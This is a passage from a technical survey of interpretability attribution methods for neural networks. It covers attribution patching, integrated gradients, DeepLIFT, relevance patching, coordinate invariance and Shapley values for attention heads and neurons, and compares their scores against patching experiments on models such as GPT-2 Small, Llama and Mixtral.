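The expressions inside the outer ReLU differ only when x₁ is below 1, and then both networks output 0, so f and g are the same function. If x₁ and x₂ are hidden units with clean values (3, 1) and corrupted values (0, 0), the output is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

In f, the argument of the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1, a ratio of ½. In g, the argument rises from 0 to 1, a ratio of 1. The scores are then:

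| Method | Scores in f (x₁, x₂) | Scores in g (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Noising activation patching | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| Attribution patching, clean gradient | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |

Sundararajan and colleagues say the failure occurs because the chain rule does not hold for ratios of finite changes. The inequality they print to show this is actually an equality, because the middle terms cancel. The example still works, because the ratio for the outer ReLU depends on the corrupted value of its argument, which is −1 in one network and 0 in the other.

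Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also scores these two networks differently, according to Sundararajan and colleagues. LRP starts from the metric and works backwards through the network, dividing the relevance of each unit among the units that feed it. Each type of layer has its own rule for this division, usually designed to keep total relevance constant across layers.

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, adapt these rules to patching. A unit's relevance in LRP is its activation multiplied by a coefficient ρ. Relevance patching, or RelP, puts ρ where attribution patching has the gradient:

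RelP score of c = (c(x) − c(x′)) · ρ

To compute ρ, they run an ordinary backward pass but treat parts of the network as constants:

| Operation | Rule in the backward pass |
|---|---|
| LayerNorm | Treat the standard deviation as a constant |
| Attention | Treat the attention weights as constants |
| Activation function of the form x · s(x) | Treat s(x) as a constant |
| Product of two signals | Halve the gradient |

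The LayerNorm rule is the same as Nanda's suggestion for attribution patching. The half rule is for gated MLPs, whose neurons multiply two signals. With a baseline of zero, input times gradient counts such a product twice, as it did for the AND gate. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this always happens in a gated MLP once s(x) is constant. Multiplying the input by any number t then multiplies the output by t², and for such functions input times gradient sums to twice the output, so halving the gradient restores completeness.

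That proof multiplies the coefficient by the activation itself, so it assumes a baseline of zero. Completeness can fail when the baseline is a corrupted run. For example, x and y might both be 1 in the clean run, with only y dropping to 0 in the corrupted run. The total effect is then 1, but the half rule gives y a score of ½ and x a score of 0.

The half rule also depends on the order of multiplication. Let the metric be xyz, with all three units equal to 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. If the network computes (xy)z, the half rule gives z a score of ½ and x and y ¼ each, because the gradient to x and y passes through two products. If the network computes x(yz), x gets ½ and the others get ¼ each. Attribution patching gives all three units a score of 1 in either order, which equals their exact noising effect.

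Even a standard activation function can have two coefficients, depending on how we describe it. SiLU multiplies x by the sigmoid of x, and its slope at x = 2 is 1.09. At that point, the rule for activation functions gives a coefficient of 0.88, the value of the sigmoid. If we instead describe SiLU as a product of two signals and differentiate the sigmoid normally, the half rule gives 0.55.

Equivalent slices have equal patch effects, so a method that gives them different scores must be wrong about at least one of them. This objection is more specific than the one from 2017, because it doesn't require us to ignore differences in mechanism. But it does not show that such a method is less accurate overall. In the DeepLIFT example, noising x₁ has an effect of 1, and both DeepLIFT scores are closer to 1 than attribution patching's score of 3. Shrikumar and colleagues also found that DeepLIFT predicted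 the effect of removing hidden neurons in an image classifier better than conductance did, though they warn that DeepLIFT uses the network's internal structure and may therefore score equivalent networks slightly differently.

The violation matters most when comparing scores between models. GPT-2 has ordinary MLPs while Llama has gated ones, so RelP applies different rules to them, and a difference in scores may come partly from the rules. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that choosing rules for each model is extra work. For ranking the components of a single model, the scores need to track patch effects well, and RelP's often do so better than those from attribution patching.

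### Changing the coordinates

We can describe an activation with different numbers without changing the network's function or mechanism. Let h be an activation vector, δ its clean value minus its corrupted value, and g the gradient of the metric with respect to h. Attribution patching gives the whole vector a score of δ · g.

Now describe the same activation by k = Ah, where A is any invertible matrix. The difference becomes Aδ. The metric as a function of k is m(A⁻¹k), and by the chain rule its gradient is (A⁻¹)ᵀg. The new score is

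(Aδ) · (A⁻¹)ᵀg = δᵀAᵀ(A⁻¹)ᵀg = δ · g

because Aᵀ(A⁻¹)ᵀ is the identity matrix. The score of the whole vector is therefore the same in any linear coordinates.

This works only if the gradient is multiplied by the difference. If we rescale a neuron so that its measured activation doubles, its gradient halves and its difference doubles, so their product stays the same. Leino and colleagues' influence measure uses only the gradient, so it would halve. Slice invariance does not exclude this, because it applies only when the neuron has the same activation in both slices.

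Scores for single coordinates are not invariant. Let the metric be 3h₁ + h₂ and the difference (1, −1). The scores are 3 and −1, with a sum of 2. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

k₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and k₂ = (h₂ − h₁)/√2

The difference becomes (0, −√2) and the metric becomes 2√2 k₁ − √2 k₂, so the scores are 0 and 2. Because the metric is linear, the scores in each set of coordinates are the exact patch effects, so a more accurate method would not remove the disagreement.

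Other rotations can give the first coordinate any score from about −1.24 to 3.24. If the axes don't have to be at right angles, the two scores can be any numbers that sum to 2. For example, (33, 1) and (−32, −2) add up to the difference (1, −1), so using them as axes gives scores of 100 and −98.

A non-linear change of coordinates can change even the attribution patching score of the whole activation. Suppose the metric is h², where h is 1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the clean run. The true effect is 3. In the denoising direction, attribution patching multiplies the slope in the corrupted run, 2, by the distance, 1, and gives 2. If the coordinate is instead k = h³, which goes from 1 to 8, the metric is k to the power 2/3. Its slope at k = 1 is 2/3, so the score is 7 × 2/3 = 14/3. In the coordinate h², the metric is linear and attribution patching gives 3. Activation patching gives 3 in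 all of these coordinates, because setting h = 2 and setting k = 8 put the network in the same state.

Researchers make this kind of choice when they score a neuron before or after its activation function. Suppose the input to a ReLU is 1 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run, and the metric is the ReLU's output. The output changes from 1 to 0, so the patch effect is 1. Scoring the neuron after the ReLU also gives 1. Scoring it before the ReLU, with the gradient from the clean run, gives 4, because the slope is 1 and the input changes by 4. *When Attribution Patching Lies* found much larger errors before the activation function in Pythia-410M, which is consistent with this example.

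### An axiom about coordinates

*Interpretability*, a short post by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, attributes an activation in one layer to the activations in an earlier layer, so the later activation takes the place of the metric. The post lists implementation invariance, completeness, dummy (which it calls sensitivity) and linearity as axioms, and adds consistency under coordinate transformations. Under this added axiom, if the coordinates of the earlier layer are rotated so that that layer's activation, measured from its baseline, lies entirely along the first axis, the first coordinate should get all the credit and the others none.

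The reason given is that hidden layers have no obvious privileged basis (a set of coordinates with a special role in the network), so any structure that matters to the computation should be independent of the coordinates. The post claims that only integrated gradients satisfies all five axioms.

Taken literally, the new axiom excludes very little. After the rotation, only the first coordinate differs between the two endpoints. A monotone path cannot move the other coordinates, because it would have to reverse direction to return them to their starting values. Every monotone path method therefore follows the straight line and gives the first coordinate all the credit. The Shapley value also gives it all the credit, since no other player changes anything.

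The proof sketch uses a stronger condition, in which the path stays where it is while the coordinates rotate. Consider a method that goes from (0, 0) to (1, 1) by changing h₁ first and then h₂. In the rotated coordinates, this path leaves the diagonal and returns. Let u be the distance along the diagonal and w the distance from it. In two dimensions, the sketch uses the function

F = u · e^(−zw²)

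with z positive. On the diagonal F equals u, and away from it F falls towards zero, more steeply for larger z. The total change in F is √2. The straight line gives all of it to u. If z is large, F is almost zero along most of the other path, so moving along the u direction there earns almost no credit, and w gets nearly all of it.

The sketch then has to rule out averages over several paths, where positive and negative credit might cancel. It says that monotone paths never give negative attributions, but that holds only for functions that never decrease, and F does decrease away from the diagonal. The conclusion is still correct for this function. The credit for u is the integral of e^(−zw²) du, so by completeness the credit for w is

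∫ (1 − e^(−zw²)) du

Along a monotone path in the original coordinates, u never decreases, so this credit cannot be negative, and it is zero only if the path stays on the diagonal. Averaging several paths therefore cannot cancel it.

The sketch also relies on Friedman's theorem to exclude every attribution method except averages over monotone paths. This step requires the extra axiom from *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*. With that axiom and the stronger condition on coordinates, the argument selects the straight line in activation space, although slice invariance would still be a reason not to choose that path.

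Even with this result, the scores of individual coordinates still depend on the basis. In the example with 3h₁ + h₂, integrated gradients gives 3 and −1 before the rotation and 0 and 2 after it, as does every other method. In the comments under the post, one of the researchers says that for a single data point, the relevant direction is trivially always the direction of the activation itself. Every activation would then be its own feature. Apollo Research wanted a small set of directions that the network reuses, so it combines the scores over a dataset by taking their root mean square. The combined score no longer satisfies completeness.

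### Whether neurons are privileged

Some parts of a network have no privileged basis, including the value vectors inside an attention head. For each position, a head in GPT-2 Small computes a value vector of 64 numbers, averages these vectors using the attention weights, and multiplies the result by an output matrix. If we apply any invertible matrix to the value vectors and its inverse just before the output matrix, the head's output stays the same on every prompt. Sundararajan and colleagues had this kind of spare freedom in the weights in mind when they argued for implementation invariance, and their reason applies here too. The choice of invertible matrix is arbitrary, but it affects the scores for the 64 separate numbers, though not the score for the whole vector.

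Neurons in an MLP are different, because the activation function acts on each one separately. Applying ReLU to (1, −1) gives (1, 0). If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, as before, the vector becomes (0, −√2), ReLU turns it into (0, 0), and rotating back leaves (0, 0). We can still describe the neurons' activations in rotated coordinates, but each new coordinate mixes the outputs of several nonlinear steps. Arora and colleagues call a basis privileged when, as here, the architecture applies operations that do not commute with rotation, which encourages features to line up with the axes.

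One study compared two ways of describing the same MLP layers in Llama 3.1 8B as the model chose between singular and plural verbs. The MLP activations are the neurons' values just after the nonlinearity. The MLP output is the product of those values and a fixed matrix, and it is added to the residual stream. For each description, the study scored every coordinate with integrated gradients on 300 pairs of prompts and kept those with the highest scores. It then replaced the rest with average values and tested the model on 40 new pairs. Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates that performed similarly. The same pattern held in two Gemma-2 models.

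Under attribution patching, the whole layer has the same score in both descriptions because the output is a linear function of the activations, even though the matrix is not invertible. By the derivation above, the comparison therefore measures only how that score is divided among the coordinates. Arora and colleagues found that the scores of individual neurons were more spread out, with more extreme values, so a few neurons accounted for more of the total.

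They hypothesize that the privileged basis explains this result, which is plausible. Rotating the neurons' activations at random and repeating the experiment would test this more directly, because the MLP output also has a different number of coordinates from the activations.

Some evidence also suggests that individual neurons have a recognisable role. Arora and colleagues asked a version of the same model 50 questions, such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. In most cases, rescaling a single neuron in layer 23 changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state. An arbitrary direction would be unlikely to have such a specific effect.

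An MLP has reasonable coordinates other than its neurons. With RelP scores, circuits made of neurons were about as small as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features, whose directions come from training rather than from the architecture. Both are well-motivated ways to describe the layer, and an attribution score is specific to the description used.

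## Symmetry and Shapley values for heads and neurons

Symmetry requires two components that do exactly the same job to get equal scores. Both forms of patching meet this requirement within a layer, but their scores can have the wrong sum, which violates completeness. The Shapley value satisfies both axioms by testing each component alongside many combinations of clean and corrupted components.

### A game with components as players

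Take n components that form a cut, such as the heads of one layer together with the other components and the skip edge that complete it. Let N be the whole set. For any subset S, let v(S) be the metric when the components in S have their clean activations and the others have their corrupted ones. With ∅ for the empty set, v(∅) = m(x′) and v(N) = m(x). The patch effects are then

denoising effect of i = v({i}) − v(∅)

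noising effect of i = v(N) − v(N without i)

If the components switch from corrupted to clean one at a time, denoising measures what component i adds when it switches first, and noising measures what it adds when it switches last.

Components i and j are interchangeable in this game if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every set S that contains neither. When S is empty, this means their denoising effects are equal. When S contains all the other components, corrupting i alone leaves the same metric as corrupting j alone, so their noising effects are equal too.

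Sundararajan and colleagues call two inputs symmetric if swapping them never changes the function. Attribution patching satisfies the same symmetry axiom for activations. If two symmetric activations are also equal, a small change to either has the same effect, so their gradients match. But two components can be interchangeable in the Shapley game even if swapping them changes the function, because the game only sets each component to its clean or corrupted value. For example, if the metric is a + b² and both units are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, switching either unit from corrupted to clean always adds 1, but attribution patching with the clean gradient gives 1 to a and 2 to b.

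The contributions in any order sum to the total effect, so the Shapley values, which average those contributions over all orders, also sum to it. Each of the n components comes first in 1/n of the orders and last in 1/n. With two components, the Shapley value is the average of the noising and denoising effects. With twelve, those two effects get a sixth of the weight, and the rest comes from states where some of the other components are patched and some are not, which patching a single component never produces.

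A single attention head is small enough to calculate Shapley values exactly. In *Circuit Fingerprints*, Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026) treat the head's queries, keys and values as three players and run the head with all eight combinations of clean and corrupted activations. The Shapley value for the queries is a weighted average of the effect of switching them, with weight 1/3 when they switch first, 1/3 when they switch last, and 1/6 for each of the two cases where they switch second. The payoff is the head's output along a direction that separates the two answers, so the shares sum to a change in that output, not an effect on the model's logits. On the name task, the queries dominate in name movers, while the keys dominate in S-inhibition heads, which turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name.

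### What the average hides and what it finds

The averages for four small games are below. Each score applies to every unit in the game.

| The metric is 1 when | Denoising | Noising | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| both of two units are clean (AND) | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| at least one of two is clean (OR) | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| at least two of three are clean | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| both of two are clean, or neither is | −1 | 1 | 0 |

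AND and OR have opposite patching scores but the same Shapley values. The metric (a + b)/2, in which the units don't interact, also gives ½ and ½. Corrupting one unit would disable the behaviour completely with AND, halfway with (a + b)/2 and not at all with OR, so the effect can't be predicted from the Shapley values alone.

The Shapley value does better than patching in the game with three units, where the metric is 1 if at least two units are clean and 0 otherwise. Switching a single unit doesn't change the metric in either run, so patching gives every unit 0 in both directions, and the average is also 0. Attribution patching gives 0 too, because the metric can be written as ab + bc + ca − 2abc, whose slopes are 0 in both runs. The Shapley value gives each unit 1/3, because the unit that switches second takes the metric from 0 to 1, and each unit is second in a third of the orders. These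 methods differ in the same way whenever a behaviour requires more than one of a group of similar components but not all of them.

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) uses a game like the last one to illustrate how the Shapley value accounts for interactions. Two neurons help if both are present or both are absent, and do harm if only one is present. The formula considers all of these cases, but each unit adds −1 if it switches first and 1 if it switches second, so its score is 0. Noising either unit changes the metric, so the Shapley value violates sensitivity in the form given earlier for components. It still satisfies the original axiom for inputs, which applies only when a single variable differs between the two runs.

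Scoring pairs as well as single units would distinguish AND from OR, because the two gates have interactions of opposite sign. But pair scores fail in larger games. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza et al., 2026) considers three binary inputs whose output is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. If absent inputs take random values, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 even when any two inputs are known. Some methods therefore score every pair 0. Others spread the three-way effect over the pairs and score each ¼ or −¼, as if two inputs interacted without the third.

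### Components in series

When components are in different layers, the sets S and N don't yet define an experiment, because we also have to decide which components recompute. There are two natural versions:

- Noising version: run the clean prompt, overwrite the components outside S with corrupted values and let those in S recompute.
- Denoising version: run the corrupted prompt, overwrite the components in S with clean values and let the others recompute.

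In the noising version, the last component to join contributes its ordinary noising effect, and in the denoising version, the first to join contributes its ordinary denoising effect.

In the earlier chain of L nodes, each node copies the one before. In the noising version, one corrupted node blocks the signal, so the metric is 1 only if S contains every node. This is an AND gate with L units. The denoising version is an OR gate, because one clean node in S is enough to make the metric 1. The nodes are interchangeable in both versions, so symmetry makes their scores equal. Completeness makes the scores sum to 1, so each node's Shapley value is 1/L.

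Inserting another copying node therefore lowers every share to 1/(L + 1), while each patch effect stays at 1. The dummy axiom doesn't set the new node's share to zero, because corrupting that node would block the signal, just as corrupting any other node would.

This dilution can also change a ranking. Suppose the metric is the sum of two separate signals, each contributing 1. One passes through three copying nodes and the other through one. The three nodes get ⅓ each and the single node gets 1, although corrupting any one of the four lowers the metric by 1. In a transformer, scoring the MLPs along with the heads could lower the scores of heads that act through MLPs without changing the scores of heads that write directly to the output.

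### Using the causal order

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, give up symmetry. They were explaining models whose input features cause one another, and argued that if one feature completely determines another, we may want to give all the credit to the cause. Their method still averages over orders, but with unequal weights:

φᵢ = Σ w(π) × [what i adds in order π]

where the weights w(π) are non-negative and sum to 1. Completeness, linearity and dummy hold for any such weights. To favour root causes, they use only orders in which causes come before their effects. To favour immediate causes, they reverse this.

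In one test, a neural network predicted from census data whether a person earns over $50,000. Frye and colleagues put age, sex, native country and race before eight other features, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it predicts several of the later features.

The architecture determines the causal order of components, but that order alone does not determine which component gets the credit. In the denoising version of the chain, the metric reaches 1 as soon as one node joins, so if earlier nodes join first, the first node gets all the credit. In the noising version, the metric stays at 0 until every node has joined, so the same order gives all the credit to the last node.

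The residual example from earlier, in which b copies a and the output is a + b, shows the difference in a network with two routes:

| Method | a | b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching, either direction | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Shapley value, either version | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Earlier node first, denoising version | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Earlier node first, noising version | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The total effect is 2, so every method except patching is complete, but they divide the credit in three different ways.

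In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) point out another problem with dropping symmetry. Take a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent binary inputs is 1. For an input with output 1, the ordinary Shapley values are ¼ each. If we declare that the first input comes before the second, with a causal link of strength zero, the asymmetric values become 0 and ½. Heads in layers 3 and 7 may likewise have no influence on each other, but ordering by layer still puts the layer 3 head first. That order gives all the credit to the layer 7 head if the two form an AND gate, and to the layer 3 head if they form an OR gate.

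Heskes and colleagues instead keep every order and change the payoff:

v(S) = average of f when an intervention sets the features in S to their actual values

When the features in S are set by intervention, the other features respond as they would in the real world. This is the denoising version of the component game, except that it uses the whole dataset instead of one corrupted run. The resulting values satisfy all the Shapley axioms. Each contribution also splits into a direct effect, with the other features' distribution held fixed, and an indirect effect through the features that respond.

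One of their examples is a model that predicts bike rentals from temperature, which depends on the season. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each degree adds 50 rentals, winter days are on average 10 degrees colder than the yearly mean, and today is a winter day only 4 degrees colder than that mean. The prediction is 200 rentals below average. If season joins first, it contributes −500, and temperature then contributes 300 because the day is warm for winter. If temperature joins first, it contributes −200 and season adds nothing. The causal Shapley values are the averages over the two orders, −250 for season and 50 for temperature. The asymmetric version gives −500 for season and 300 for temperature.

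Heskes and colleagues think the better choice depends on context, and cite theories of how people assign causes. According to some, people average over different scenarios; according to others, they blame the root cause when events happen in sequence. These theories are relevant if the aim is an explanation that people find natural, but they give no reason to think that one division describes a network's heads more accurately.

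Both methods are easier to apply inside a network than to census data, because the network's wiring is known and the experimenter can run any intervention. *shapr* (2025), a software package that implements both methods, requires the user to supply at least a partial causal order. For causal Shapley values, the user must also specify which groups of features have a hidden common cause.

### Scoring edges

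*Shapley Flow* avoids dilution by scoring edges and requiring completeness only on each cut. Each edge is a channel that passes on the value of its source. Every channel starts with its corrupted value, and the channels then update one at a time. An edge's score is the change in output that its update causes, averaged over the update sequences that are consistent on every cut. Averaging is necessary because edges can interact, as in an OR gate.

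In the chain, every cut crosses one edge, so every edge scores 1 however many nodes we insert. In the residual example, the skip edge, the edge from a to b and the edge from b to the output each score 1, and the edges crossing either cut sum to 2. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg define a node's importance as the sum of its outgoing edges, so a scores 2 and b scores 1, the same as with patching. This agreement depends on the example being additive, since the two edges of an AND or OR gate still score ½ each.

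The method was built for graphs of a few input features, and a transformer has far more edges than nodes. GPT-2 Small has 9,504 edges between its 144 heads, counting one edge from each head to every head in a later layer and excluding the MLPs. The scores also have the Shapley value's main weakness, because an edge that scores ½ may belong to either kind of gate.

### Cost, sampling and the ablation value

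An exact Shapley calculation requires the metric for every subset of components. The 144 heads of GPT-2 Small have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, so for large sets researchers sample random orders of the components. Each order takes about as many evaluations as there are components and gives one contribution for each component.

Scores from complete sampled orders always have the right sum, because the contributions in each order do, but they satisfy symmetry only on average. In an AND gate, whichever unit joins last gets the full credit, so ten sampled orders could easily give scores of 0.7 and 0.3 instead of 0.5 each. With 1,000 orders, the typical error falls to about 0.016.

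The early applications replaced missing components with an average or a zero instead of an activation from a corrupted run. This choice changes both the total effect and how it is divided among the components. Suppose a gate's two units, a and b, are both 1 on the prompt of interest and ½ on average. With mean ablation, the AND gate ab falls from 1 to ¼, and each unit's Shapley value is ⅜. The OR gate a + b − ab falls from 1 to ¾, and each unit gets ⅛. With zero ablation, each unit gets ½ in both gates.

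Ghorbani and Zou used mean ablation in 2020 on Inception-v3, an image classifier. The players were its 17,216 filters (units that each detect one pattern across an image), and the payoff was classification accuracy. They put all the layers into one game because separate games would miss interactions between layers. They made this feasible with two shortcuts: they stopped evaluating an order once so many filters were missing that the model no longer worked, and they kept sampling only the filters whose place in the top 100 was still uncertain. On a smaller network, each shortcut saved roughly a factor of ten. Because the second shortcut gives filters different numbers of samples, the scores no longer have to sum exactly to the total.

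Removing the 10 filters with the highest Shapley values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters made no difference. Removing about 30 reduced the model to guessing, but it took twice as many when the filters were ranked by conductance. Removing the top 20 filters for the carousel class cut accuracy on carousels to 8% when they were ranked by Shapley value and to 40% when they were ranked by conductance. Ranking by Shapley value also worked better than ranking by the effect of removing each filter alone. This is good evidence that Shapley values find filters that matter together, though the test favours them because they are averages over the removal of many filters.

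The scores depended strongly on the payoff. When Ghorbani and Zou scored the same filters by how much they helped an attacker fool the model, the rank correlation with the accuracy scores was only 0.3. The payoff also matters for completeness. With accuracy as the payoff, the Shapley scores add up to the difference in accuracy between the full model and one with every filter ablated, although the paper describes them as dividing up the model's whole accuracy. These two totals are nearly equal for a classifier with a thousand classes, because guessing is almost never right, but they differ greatly for Ghorbani and Zou's second model, which chooses between two genders.

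Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, scaled the approach to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model whose 32 layers each contain eight sub-networks, called experts, and use two of them for each token. They sampled 1,000 orders of the 256 experts, excluding missing experts from the computation, and measured performance on arithmetic, language identification and capital cities. At one evaluation per expert in each order, that is about 256,000 evaluations, whereas testing the full model and then removing each expert alone would require 257. The sampling run took just under nine days on one A100 processor.

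One expert in the first layer contributed far more than the rest. Removing it lowered average accuracy from 87.8% by 16%, while removing the other seven experts in that layer had little effect. Dixit and colleagues then used the arithmetic scores to remove experts on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems on which the model scores about 65%. Removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts lowered accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing a single high-scoring one, and removing the top 40 lowered it to zero. They acknowledge that individual scores can't be used to tell whether two units are redundant, and propose studying pairs.

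### Every subset of ten heads

With few enough players, researchers can keep the payoff of every subset instead of averaging them. Aghilar and colleagues took ten heads from the name-task circuit in GPT-2 Small and measured the logit difference for all 1,024 subsets, averaged over 30 prompts. They replaced each missing head's activation with its average on sentences with three unrelated names. Five repetitions with different prompts took about 21 minutes on one CPU.

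They report three numbers for each head: what it adds when the other nine are ablated, and the smallest and largest amounts it adds to any subset. These are the results for six of the heads:

| Head | Other nine ablated | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.6 (S-inhibition) | 0.47 | 0.32 | 1.82 |
| 5.5 (induction) | 0.37 | 0.22 | 1.51 |
| 9.6 (name mover) | 0.15 | −1.21 | 0.19 |
| 9.9 (name mover) | −0.05 | −0.27 | 0.53 |
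| 10.0 (name mover) | −0.24 | −0.25 | 0.78 |
| 4.11 (previous token) | −0.02 | −0.04 | 0.44 |

They don't report Shapley values, although the 1,024 payoffs are enough to calculate them exactly. Each head's Shapley value is an average of its gains, so it must lie between the smallest and largest gain. For head 9.9, that range includes zero, so even the sign of the average depends on how often the other heads are present.

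The name movers probably depend on the S-inhibition heads to copy the right name. Without those heads, a name mover may copy the repeated name, which lowers the logit difference.

Aghilar and colleagues conclude that activation patching nearly misses heads 10.0, 9.9 and 4.11, but they compare against only one form of it. Their patching score restores a single head while the other nine stay ablated, which is similar to denoising. Noising starts from the intact model, where the heads that a component interacts with are still present. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, head 4.11 had the seventh-largest patch effect of any head on this task. Aghilar and colleagues' experiment is therefore better evidence against patching in only one direction than against activation patching in general.

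The full set of payoffs also shows which heads work together. For every pair, Aghilar and colleagues found the subset in which the two heads cooperate most and the one in which they overlap most. Cooperation was strongest between induction head 5.5 and the S-inhibition heads, averaging 0.383 against an overlap of 0.003. Overlap was strongest, at 0.226, between heads 5.5 and 3.0, which both detect the repeated name and showed no cooperation. Among the ten heads, pairs of name movers cooperated more than they overlapped, averaging 0.272 against 0.165, as did pairs of S-inhibition heads, averaging 0.200 against 0.039. These averages don't support the paper's description of heads with the same role as mainly redundant.

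A head's measured contribution also depends on which heads are included as players. When Aghilar and colleagues extended the game to 26 heads, the gain from head 8.6 with all the others ablated fell from 0.47 to 0.02, because more of the heads it depends on were missing. Heads 10.7 and 11.10, which normally lower the logit difference, raised it by more than 1 when they were the only ones left. In other subsets, they lowered it by as much as 2.0 and 1.5, respectively.

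## Tests of attribution scores against interventions

Researchers have tested attribution scores against interventions in several ways, and a method can do well on one test and badly on another. In the OR gate from earlier, noising either unit alone leaves the metric unchanged, but noising both lowers it by 1. Activation patching in the noising direction gives each unit a score of 0, while the Shapley value gives each ½.

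| Use of the scores | Scores of 0 and 0 | Scores of ½ and ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the effect of noising one unit | Exact | Too high by ½ |
| Add them to predict the effect of noising both | Too low by 1 | Exact |
| Keep the high scorers as a circuit | Leaves out both units, so the circuit fails | Keeps both units |

Completeness guarantees a correct prediction only for noising every component of a cut together. If the effects of patching each component separately don't add up to the total effect, any complete set of scores must get at least one of them wrong. So there is no general reason to expect complete scores to predict the effects of single patches better than incomplete ones.

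### Vision models in 2018

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared four scores on Inception, an image classifier, using 100 ImageNet images. For each image, they took the ten filters with the highest conductance, removed each one alone, and measured the drop in the score of the top label before the softmax. They repeated the process for the other methods. They ran a similar test on a network that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, with 256 filters and 100 inputs. These are the Pearson correlations between the scores and the effects of removal:

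| Score | Complete? | ImageNet | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | No | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Internal influence (average gradient) | No | 0.49 | −0.43 |
| Gradient times activation | No | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | Yes | 0.79 | 0.88 |

Dhamdhere and colleagues call the high correlations for gradient times activation an artefact, because removing one filter at a time is much like computing a gradient in one large step. That is a fair objection if the scores are meant to measure importance in some broader sense. But the resemblance is useful for predicting single removals, and gradient times activation did better at this, although it does not satisfy completeness. Conductance was also at a disadvantage because it describes the change from a baseline image, on which a filter's output need not be zero.

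They also use the sentiment results to argue for completeness, which they say gives conductance the right scale. But gradient times activation had a higher correlation than conductance, even though it is not complete. Both methods include a factor for the size of the activation or its change, which internal influence lacks. The experiment supports including that factor, which a method can do without being complete.

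Conductance did better when filters were removed together. On average, removing 3.7 high-conductance filters changed the network's prediction, and only 3 of the 100 images needed more than ten removals. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for only 5 images. Dhamdhere and colleagues report no such figure for gradient times activation, which had done best on single removals.

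Conductance beat gradient times activation at selecting filters for a new classifier. Dhamdhere and colleagues chose four sets of five labels, scored the filters on about 30 images per label, and trained a linear classifier on the filters with the highest scores. With five filters, the classifier was right 69% of the time for conductance and 57% for gradient times activation. With twenty, the gap was smaller (88% against 84%). This test measures whether a filter's activity identifies a class, without intervening on the network. A filter's activity can identify a class even if the network makes little use of that filter.

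Shrikumar and colleagues, in their 2018 paper on conductance, tested joint ablation directly. They used a classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with an all-black image as the baseline. In each of two convolutional layers, they took the 10% of neurons whose activations differed most from the baseline, set them all to their baseline values, and compared the change in output with the sum of those neurons' scores. The output was the score of the top digit minus the average over all ten digits. The mean absolute errors were:

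| Method | Complete? | Implementation invariant? | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times difference | No | Yes | 457.3 | 255.3 |
| Neuron integrated gradients, 10 steps | Yes | Yes | 457.9 | 255.5 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule only | Yes | No | 454.4 | 255.1 |
| DeepLIFT, default rules | Yes | No | 422.2 | 145.7 |

Integrating the gradient made almost no difference, and using 100 steps instead of 10 didn't help. A likely reason is the black baseline. In a ReLU network without biases, dimming an image towards black scales every activation equally and switches no ReLU on or off, so the gradient stays constant along the path from image to baseline. Gradient times difference is then complete as well, and the two methods agree. If the biases are small, this holds approximately, so the experiment can hardly distinguish a complete method from an incomplete one.

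The default version of DeepLIFT had the lowest errors, but its violation of implementation invariance can't be the reason. The Rescale-only version also violates that axiom, and it did no better than the gradient methods in the second layer. The two versions satisfy the same axioms in the table, yet their errors differ by more than 100. In the fully connected layers, the default version uses the RevealCancel rule, which its designers added to handle cases where both the Rescale rule and integrated gradients fail.

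### Scoring edges in language models

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which ranks all edges by the absolute value of their attribution patching scores and keeps the top ones as the circuit. To check the scores, they patched the edges of a small attention-only model that completes Python docstrings. The scores matched the effects of patching only weakly, with an R² of 0.27 (a correlation of about 0.52).

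Syed and colleagues found a line of best fit with a slope of 0.53 and conclude that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. If they used ordinary least squares, the slope doesn't support that conclusion, because it equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads. The correlation was 0.52, so the two sets of scores have almost the same spread, and the slope is low because the fit is weak. Attribution patching did overestimate the effects of some individual edges. As Syed and colleagues moved the activations gradually towards the corrupted values, the effect grew quickly at first and then more slowly, so extrapolating from the initial rate overstated the full change.

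Despite the weak fit, EAP was good at recovering known circuits. Syed and colleagues compared it with ACDC, an automated search that patches edges and prunes those with little effect. They used circuits that researchers had found by hand for three tasks: the name task, docstring completion, and predicting a later year. Over the range of possible cut-offs, EAP distinguished the edges in these circuits from other edges better than ACDC did on two tasks. On the third, ACDC did better when its metric was the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's whole output distribution moves.

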